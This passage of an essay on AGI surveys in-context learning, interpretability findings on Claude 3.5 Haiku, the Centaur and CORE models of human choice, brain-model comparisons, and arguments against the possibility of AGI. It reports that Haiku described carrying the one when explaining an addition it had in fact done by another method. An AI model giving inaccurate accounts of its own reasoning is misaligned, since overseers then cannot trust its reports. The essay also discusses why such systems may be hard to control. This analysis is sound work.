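> blue lamp, 12 → LAM-B-12
> green table, 5 →

A capable model continues with TAB-G-5. The shop invented the code, so the model can't have memorised it. The line about the chair fits two rules, because the middle letter could be the first letter of "red" or the last letter of "chair". Suppose the model first treats the two rules as equally likely. For the lamp, the colour rule predicts B and the other rule predicts P. If each rule gives its own letter a 98% chance and every other letter 0.08%, seeing B changes the odds from even to about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the colour rule. The model then gives G nearly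 all the probability for the table's middle letter.

Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining as a way to make a network approximate this kind of updating, even though the network contains no such list of rules and odds. Updating this way would help with prediction because ordinary text is full of glossaries, price lists and exercises with worked answers. A network that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better, whatever the subject is. So next-token prediction favours a general skill at working out what the task is, as well as particular skills.

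In Delétang and colleagues' compression experiment, Chinchilla compressed the later parts of a 2,048-byte piece better than the beginning, for images and speech as well as text. Its parameters were fixed, so it must have picked up some regularities in the data from the earlier bytes.

### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it uses a procedure or a very large store of remembered cases. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A single unit in a network usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million units, called *features*, which more often stand for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others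 on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

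They also had the model write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

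This planning covered a single line. People usually outline a plan before a hard calculation, but in Mint's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language*, the mathematician Terence Tao says language models work through long mathematical arguments as a "stream of consciousness", going by what should come next. The two accounts can both be right, because a model may prepare a rhyme eight words ahead and still have no outline for a proof. Tao is also describing the models' written working, not the activity of units inside the network.

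The best evidence on breadth comes from addition. For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other looked up the last digits, 6 and 9, and found that the answer must end in 5. Together these give 95. The model had learned the table of single-digit sums, just as in the storage example, but it did not work from right to left and carry. (When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one.)

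The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text with no visible sum. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The same mechanism also helped fill in a table of astronomical measurements and a column of business costs. A network that reuses mechanisms in this way doesn't need a separate one for every task.

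Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses parts across languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that largely the same features were active in the middle of the network. They could change "opposite" to "synonym", "small" to "hot", or one language to another without changing the other two. English was still a sort of default. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. This fits the idea that larger networks find more general solutions, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

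Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their best cases to publish. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their work shows that training can produce real procedures, but not how much of a model's behaviour depends on them.

### Broad but uneven skills

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) illustrates the range of tasks one model could do by November 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In tests before its release, the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers move large pieces of software between systems. It also took 30 hours to put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.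 Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents worked on the proof and that a similar number built a prototype operating system in eight days.

AI has improved fastest at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of simple word problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (February 2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams still said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that work with Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof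 has 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

Claude also took the record in a search for unusual elliptic curves, but soon lost it. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. From a few known solutions, they can often construct infinitely many more. The *rank* of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions they need to start with, and curves of high rank are very hard to find. According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, it took people more than 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then gave Claude a fairly simple prompt, and within days they had curves of rank at least 30 and 31.

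According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun set the previous record in 2024, and the rank 31 curve appeared on August 23, 2026. By October 17, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), an entry in a public list of such records, gives 32 independent solutions for the new curve. Such solutions prove that a curve has a high rank, but they don't show how it was found. Epoch AI, which had set rank 30 as a challenge, hoped that an AI solution would come from a useful new idea, and we can't tell from the curves alone whether Claude had one. The same question is open for the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and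 mathematicians are still studying Alpöge's proof to see what it contains.

Models are better at mathematics than at other subjects partly because they get more practice at it. Training on prediction gives a model some ability in almost every subject, but reinforcement learning adds most where programs can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. *Understanding AI* suggests that models could end up solving the hardest problems in mathematics but struggling to plan a wedding.

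Whether this counts against generality depends on the kind of gap. Some gaps belong to a single subject, often because developers had little training material for it. A model that is poor at judging wine isn't narrow for that reason, any more than a brilliant surgeon who can't cook. Other weaknesses affect every subject, and these count heavily against calling a system AGI. Genewein and colleagues name difficulty with very long tasks and robust planning, as well as the lack of lasting learning. A model that can't arrange a wedding because the work takes months and the plans keep changing will also fail at running a building site, or any other long project with many people in it.

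Uneven skills don't make a model narrow. Chinchilla compressed photographs, and a current model can learn a shop's private code from two examples, though nobody built either model for these tasks. The argument about oversight depends on this breadth and doesn't require a model to be equally good at every task. Genewein and colleagues expect progress to be uneven. They conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects.

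## How closely do these systems reproduce human thinking?

A machine can do what a person does without doing it in the same way. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but a bird flaps its wings and an aeroplane uses an engine. On a cognitive task, a machine is a *functional match* for a human if it gives the same outputs, by whatever internal process. It is a *structural match* if it also reaches them by a process organised like the human one. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a remembered last digit, so its addition matches a schoolchild's in function but hardly in structure.

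AI systems can match the structure of human thinking to different degrees. Even an aeroplane shares something with a bird, because both get lift from air moving past a wing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth's 1945 remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. No useful model copies everything, so researchers have to decide which parts of the human process matter. A model of how people remember a shopping list should probably forget items as people do, but it doesn't need to reproduce the brain's blood supply.

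### Predicting what people choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each record is a text transcript of a whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The training penalised only errors in predicting the key presses. It kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted an added set equal to 0.15% of their number.

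Many of the experiments are simple games. In the *two-step task*, a player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the green planet 30% of the time, and ship B's odds are reversed. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that gradually changes. People play with a mix of two strategies. Suppose ship A makes one of its rare trips to the green planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take ship A again, while a player who plans using the routes will switch to ship B, because it usually goes to the green planet.

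Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments unlike those in its training. The table converts their scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice the person made. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
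| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A game with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its large lead in the three-option game somewhat overstates its advantage, because Binz and colleagues had set the specialised model's parameters using a two-option game. In the new game, that model did little better than chance (33%).

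Predicting a person's next choice is easier for a model that can see everything the person has done so far, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole games by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In a game where players chose between two options with uncertain payoffs, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure repetition, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's do. It also predicted the moves of human players in economic games with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial player with 35%, and the people in the original study had shown the same pattern.

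People were slower to decide when Centaur was less certain what they would choose. Binz and colleagues count this as a success beyond predicting the choices themselves. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that it adds no independent evidence, since any model that predicts choices well will be uncertain about the hard ones.

### Does Centaur use the instructions?

A good score can come from a poor method. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University looked for one in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur's predictions were best and altered the text in three ways:

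- They removed the instructions but kept the description of what the participant saw and did.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, so that Centaur saw only a string of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would do no better than chance when the text no longer described it, and would always answer J when told to. But Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only the key presses. It did best with the original text, so it made some use of the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

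The false instruction to press J every time is a weaker test than it seems. The text after it still recorded the choices of real people, who had not always pressed J. After seeing a participant ignore an instruction 20 times in a row, a reader should expect the participant to ignore it again. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, and following the instruction would have made its predictions worse. Removing the instructions is not a decisive test either, because a reader can often work out the rules of a game from a record of play.

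The string of key presses is much harder to explain away because it gives no hint of the task, but it does contain people's habits. Suppose people in a two-option game repeat their last choice 75% of the time. A program using only this fact would give their choices a typical probability of 57%, the same as the specialised models' average in the table. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

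Such habits are part of human behaviour, so it is legitimate for a model to capture them. But much of Centaur's lead then comes from predicting how people press keys, and less from capturing how they think about spaceships or payoffs. The specialised models were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues gave each of them one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to a person's habits as it processed the session.

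The Centaur team has not answered this criticism directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team did not respond to questions about the Zhejiang test before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the whole programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

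In a later paper from the same group, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments. Centaur's extra training still improved its predictions on these tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, so it had done more than memorise its 160 experiments. But people show habits such as repeating their last choice in many experiments, so a model that had learned mainly these habits could also make better predictions on new ones.

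### A much smaller rival

The other paper is more of a change of direction. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call Centaur a black box and offer a replacement, CORE, which they built from established principles of psychology. CORE has 452,608 parameters, against Centaur's 70 billion. It turns the text of an experiment into speech sounds and passes them through six layers of memory. Each layer predicts its input from what it has stored, and then stores only the error in that prediction. Old contents fade, and the context determines how fast they fade and how strongly new ones register. For a memory that holds a single number m, the rule is

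new m = a·m + b·(x − a·m),

where x is what actually happened, a is the share of the old memory that survives and b is the learning rate. If the memory predicts a reward of 0.6, the reward is 1, nothing has faded (a = 1) and b is 0.25, the prediction rises to 0.7.

For people who were not in its training data, CORE gave the choices they actually made a typical probability of 64%, compared with 52% for Centaur, and it did better in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison gives CORE an advantage because its training covered all of these experiments, while Centaur's covered only some. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary network of similar dimensions that Binz and Schulz trained on the same choices. That network reached 58%, and CORE did better in every study.

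When CORE played the experiments itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had reported in people. It did worst on language and social judgment, probably because it was trained only on psychology experiments. It also failed to reproduce some signs of planning in the two-step task, and it contains no planning mechanism. But its learning rates tended to fall as evidence accumulated within a game, and its memory reset when a new game began. Psychologists had proposed both patterns for people, and Binz and Schulz had not programmed either into CORE.

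CORE's structure resembles human thinking more closely than Centaur's does, because each part of CORE corresponds to something psychologists think people do. But Binz and Schulz say that only its principles are interpretable, not its computations. CORE could be wrong about many details of how people think and still predict their choices well. CORE and Centaur are very different systems, yet both can predict human choices, so we can't tell from successful prediction which of them, if either, works as we do.

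### The ascription fallacy

People who switch to ship B after a lucky trip to the green planet do so because they have a mental map of the routes. Centaur sometimes switches too, but concluding that it must also have a map would commit the *ascription fallacy*, which is explaining a machine's human-like output by the process that produces the same output in people. Da Pelo and colleagues charge Centaur's developers with this fallacy. They point out that Centaur was trained directly to match human choices, so we should expect it to match them whatever process it uses.

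This criticism fits Centaur's early publicity better than the published article. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's developers first presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, then toned this down. The published article leaves developing the model into a theory to future research. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and doubt that anyone can develop it into a theory, because a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but training like Centaur's could fit data in which they did.

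Bowers and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that ordinary chatbots could match people as well as Centaur does. They gave five chatbots a file about the rewards in the two-step task and scored their predictions of 300 human decisions. The typical probabilities ranged from 56% to 58%, not far below Centaur's 60%. But the researchers had to estimate the chatbots' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. When they removed the reward information for the current round, two of the chatbots fell to between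 50% and 51%, which is about chance. The chatbots' success therefore depended on information that people don't have when they choose, so the experiment is weak evidence against Centaur.

Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur's structure. Theories of human learning suggest that a player of the two-step task learns from each reward as it arrives, plans with a map of the routes, keeps the first choice in mind until the outcome, and can hold only three or four items in memory. Da Pelo and colleagues credit Centaur only with keeping the choice in mind, which gives it 0.17 out of 1. They mark planning as absent because Centaur's design contains no explicit planning step. However, training can produce steps that nobody designed, such as the step through Texas that Lindsey and colleagues found when a model went from Dallas to Austin. Training might also have given Centaur a map of the routes.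 The critics are right that Centaur's choices can't prove this, but its design can't rule it out, so somebody would have to look inside the trained network to find out.

### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can look for a structural match by comparing activity inside a model with activity in a brain. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used recordings of three people who had listened to 10 hours of audiobooks in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. They gave the same text to 22 models and picked nine layers in each, from early to late. For each layer, they found how long after the start of a word its activity best matched the brain recording. They then calculated the correlation, r, between a layer's depth and the time of its best match. The value of r would be 1 if deeper layers always matched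 later brain activity in perfect proportion, and about 0 if depth and time were unrelated.

Early layers matched early brain responses and deep layers matched later ones. For the average of nine well-known models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the brain response it matched was 0.99. Untrained versions of the same models didn't show this order, so it comes from training and not just from having layers. The order also appeared in two models with quite different designs from the standard one.

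Model size had a large effect on r. Pythia is a family of eight models of different sizes, all trained the same way on the same text. In the smallest, with 14 million parameters, r was 0.44, which could be chance with only nine layers. In the largest, with 12 billion, it was 0.96. The gains levelled off among the biggest models. Context had a similar effect. In one Llama model, r rose from 0.19 when the model was given each word alone to 0.93 when it was given 1,000 words of context.

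These correlations measure order, so an r of 0.96 doesn't mean that the model accounts for 96% of what the brain does, or even most of it. The study also had only three listeners, although the researchers checked that the pattern held for each of them.

Jia reached a much more negative result in May 2026, when controls explained all 146 integrated comparisons. A control is a simpler property that could produce the same match. For example, rare words tend to be long, so they take more time to hear. If a brain responds differently to long words and a model responds differently to rare ones, their activity will rise and fall together even if they process words in unrelated ways. If the match disappears once researchers account for word length, it isn't good evidence that the brain and the model share a mechanism.

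Both findings can be true, because a real pattern can have a simple explanation. A listener has to recognise a word before fitting it into the story, and a language model starts with the word itself and mixes in more of the context layer by layer. Their activity may line up in time only because both go from single words to meaning in context. Raugel and colleagues tested one simple explanation, that the order depends on how predictable each word is, and found the same order for surprising words. That doesn't rule out every other simple explanation, so the shared order is probably best seen as a very coarse structural match.

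The results for Pythia show that size itself makes a difference, since the training was otherwise the same, but they don't settle the matter. Larger models predict text better, so they pick up more of its grammar and meaning, which human listeners also pick up. A larger model could therefore resemble the brain more closely just by extracting more from the same sentences, without extracting it in the same way.

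Centaur's brain results are open to similar doubts. Binz and colleagues (2025) found that its extra training made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans from 94 people playing the two-step task. For five people reading sentences, the gain in correlation was only 0.007 and not statistically significant in any single layer. Da Pelo and colleagues showed chatbots an example of activity values for 14 brain regions and had them write further values while playing the game. They report that values written by chatbots without Centaur's training can correlate highly with real scans. A chatbot has no brain regions, but it can easily get a high correlation of this kind by writing plausible numbers.

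### More useful but less like people

The models that companies sell behave less like people than the models they are built from. Binz and colleagues (2026) assembled experiments with 208,021 participants and compared *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with versions that had further training. Almost every kind of further training made the models worse at predicting human responses. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. The effects were small, but they appeared in all three model families the researchers tested.

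The gap between base models and those trained to follow instructions is also growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, this training reduced accuracy at predicting people by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation, 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality and other details barely changed its predictions of that person.

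The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training overwrites them because it aims at correct answers. They found that greater decisiveness in the further-trained models could not fully explain the losses.

A system can match people's successes without matching their behaviour. A model of human arithmetic should make the mistakes that people make, but accounting software should avoid them. Developers mostly want correct answers, which they can judge without knowing how people reach them. As long as that is their aim, AI systems may keep gaining human abilities while becoming less like humans.

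### Which match the control argument needs

The argument that AI systems may be hard to control depends only on their matching what people do well, by whatever method. A system could find a security flaw in an operating system without searching as an engineer would. Even if Centaur's critics were right on every point, that would not weaken the claim that machines reproduce many human abilities. Centaur's lack of a human memory limit in the two-step task does not weaken the argument about control either, because a person who forgot nothing would be harder to supervise.

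When an AI system's internal workings only weakly resemble human thinking, its mistakes are also harder to predict, because people predict one another by assuming that other minds work like their own. A teacher who sees a child write 85 for 36 + 59 knows that the child forgot to carry, and knows which sums to set next. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method includes a rough estimate of the sum, and could just as easily give 105 if that estimate were too high. A teacher who believed its explanation that it carries the one would look for the wrong mistakes.

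Human intuition is of some use in predicting these systems. They learned from human writing, and base models predict people's choices fairly well, so in ordinary situations they will often do what a person would do. Our intuitions are least reliable in situations that human writing seldom covers, and for models whose later training has moved them furthest from human habits. Even a close structural match to the human mind would not guarantee control, since employers have long experience of human minds and some employees still steal from them. But employers know what usually tempts people, so they have some idea where to look for theft.

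## Could the brain do something that no computer can?

Machines could reproduce many human abilities by methods of their own and still never reach the rest, if the brain did something that no computer can do. The usual argument against such a barrier has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can calculate what any physical system will do, as closely as anyone needs.
3. People's cognitive abilities depend on physical processes in the brain and body, and on nothing else.

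If all three are true, a computer with the right program could in principle do any cognitive task that a person can. It doesn't follow that anyone could find that program or afford to run it.

The premise about computers grew out of what is now called the *Church-Turing thesis*, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in 1936. Roughly, the thesis is that a very simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, as in long division. But brains may not work by following rules, so the thesis doesn't cover them. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended it, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A Turing machine can't do this exactly for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a quantum computer that could. Ordinary computers can still approximate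 quantum systems, although the computation needed may grow enormously with the number of particles.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody has proved Deutsch's principle. They have also argued in two editions of a book that AGI is mathematically impossible. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, they say, someone would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a description of everything that acts on them, and nobody could measure all that. They are strict materialists, and they claim that we can never obtain a model of the brain, not that its workings would be uncomputable if we knew them.

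So the dispute is mostly about how far "possible in principle" is from "possible for us". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The history of porcelain, which *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij) tells for a different purpose, shows that this gap can be wide and still be closed. Europeans owned Chinese porcelain for centuries without knowing how to make it, until an alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708. In 1794 an English potter made another kind using the ash of cattle bones, a recipe different from the Chinese one.

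### What a network can represent

Defenders of AGI also appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and a separate team led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. With enough units, such a network can match any continuous function as closely as you like, as long as the inputs stay within fixed limits. (A function is continuous if its output never jumps.)

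For example, a neural network can approximate the outdoor temperature over one day. A unit can act almost like a switch that goes from 0 to 1 at a chosen time. With 24 such units, each adding or subtracting the right number of degrees, the network's output follows the temperature in hourly steps. With 1,440 units, the steps are one minute long.

The theorem leaves three practical questions open. The first is how large the network must be. If the output depended on 20 inputs instead of one, and each needed 24 steps, this crude method would take 24²⁰ patches, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Real networks need far fewer units because the functions people care about have regularities. The second is whether training will find the right parameters, since the theorem proves only that they exist. The third is how to handle a function that changes. The theorem applies to a fixed function, so a staircase fitted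 to a day in July would not fit one in January.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) surveys reasons for doubting language models. Many are doubts about whether a network could learn human-level use of language from a feasible amount of data, even granting that a large enough network could represent it. These include the arguments from changing conditions and from computational difficulty.

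### Can past data prepare a machine for a changing world?

Landgrebe and Smith base their case on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if one long run gives the same average as many separate runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because the average is about 3.5 whether one person rolls 1,000 times or 1,000 people roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies such processes in economics. In each round, a player's wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round. The table shows what happens to players who start with £100.

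| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 20 | £265 | £35 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

A few very lucky players account for the high average. After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have lost money.

Training has a similar weakness, according to Landgrebe and Smith. It reduces a network's average error on past examples, but this predicts future error only if future examples come from the same source in the same proportions. A program that forecast a supermarket's sales from ten years of records would have failed in the first week of a pandemic lockdown. They argue that human minds and their surroundings are always changing in this way, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate. In conversation, for instance, each remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions for the next.

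The gamble itself doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can learn its rule and use it to calculate every figure in the table. The gamble is non-ergodic but still easy to model, because the odds and the multipliers never change. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too regular to represent real complex systems, so their case depends on the further claim that minds and their surroundings have too few lasting regularities to learn from. Some things do change without warning, but English grammar changes slowly, and gravity and people's dislike of pain hardly change at all.

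The argument may also rule out human intelligence, because a brain, too, can learn only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So at least one physical system, the brain, has it. They would answer that a computer needs a mathematical model and a brain does not. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a machine could never acquire whatever the brain uses instead.

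A serious practical problem remains. A network with fixed parameters can fail badly when conditions move away from those in its training, and current models learn nothing lasting while in use. They can partly compensate, for example by looking things up or learning a new task from examples in the prompt. We need to measure how well such remedies work, because we can't determine that in advance from ergodic theory.

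### Does a capable machine have to copy a brain?

One premise of Landgrebe and Smith's book is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport (2023) attacks this premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He distinguishes *simulating* a person's ability, which takes only a functional match, from *emulating* it, which also means going through the same steps. He argues that AI needs only simulation. It doesn't need to match any particular person either, because people vary a great deal and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

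It also doesn't need to be perfect. The book asks that driverless cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable either, and that driverless cars need only reduce the total number of serious accidents. People also act on models that leave out nearly everything. A driver who tried to account for every leaf on the road couldn't drive.

Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would contradict itself. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but they don't show that it would contradict logic or the laws of physics. They show only that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system. They rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to claim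 that none ever will. They also cite specialists on complex systems, but Rapaport found that these specialists describe such systems as algorithmic.

The 2026 essay doesn't fill this gap. In it, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required. They add that much of human intelligence is practical skill that operates below consciousness, and that no training data for it could ever exist. But a robot can learn to walk by trial and error, using data from its own falls, even though nobody can write down how to keep their balance.

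### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues do offer a proof, which comes from the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a problem of size 60 takes under four millionths of a second with the n² method and about 36 years with the 2ⁿ method. At size 100, the slower method takes about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if every method of solving it becomes impractically slow in this way as the problem grows.

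To show that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can collect perfect records of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

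- s is a situation, and A(s) is what the program does in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random choice would look human.
- ε is a small margin above chance. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast.

The standard is very low. If a person might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, a random choice looks human 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that. The learning method doesn't even have to work every time.

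The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets the condition.
2. Now consider a puzzle. Someone supplies a stream of examples, each with the label "yes" or "no", and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable.
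3. Run Ingenia's method on the examples several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

Like most results of this kind, the result depends on an assumption that most experts believe but nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check). Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

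*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the proof switches from one kind of data to another. Ingenia needed a method that works on records of human behaviour, but the third step runs it on the examples from the puzzle, which could follow any pattern. A method might learn from human records and fail on those examples, because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess, which excludes almost every conceivable pattern of moves. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

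Guerzhoy adds that nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour. If we replace "AGI" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, the same proof shows that no machine can feasibly learn to do it. Yet neural networks have done it well since 2012, partly because built-in assumptions such as convolution suit photographs. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, but delivery firms plan good routes every day. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that, despite a hardness result, a particular case may have a regularity to exploit, or an approximate answer may be good enough.

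People can carry out some procedures whose results nobody can predict from examples, but this isn't enough to repair the proof. For example, a clerk who encrypts messages with a secret, random key produces text that no learner could predict. Another clerk without the key couldn't predict it either, so this isn't a human ability that machines lack. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a reason to think that the hard cases matter. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that no such proof exists, or that AGI is learnable.

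Van Rooij and Guest still hold to their conclusion. Their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of people. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. The release cites their earlier research as support but doesn't answer the objection about arbitrary data. Until they answer it, the theorem gives no reason to expect a barrier.

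Guerzhoy also has a more general reply to arguments from intractability. Evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP. This is a good reason to doubt that the problem is hopeless, but solving it could still take a great deal of computation, since evolution took billions of years and involved a planet full of organisms.

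Even a sound version of the theorem would matter less to the argument about control than it seems to, because Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might have done. A system that found better answers than any human would fail this test, but failing would not make it easier to supervise.

### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

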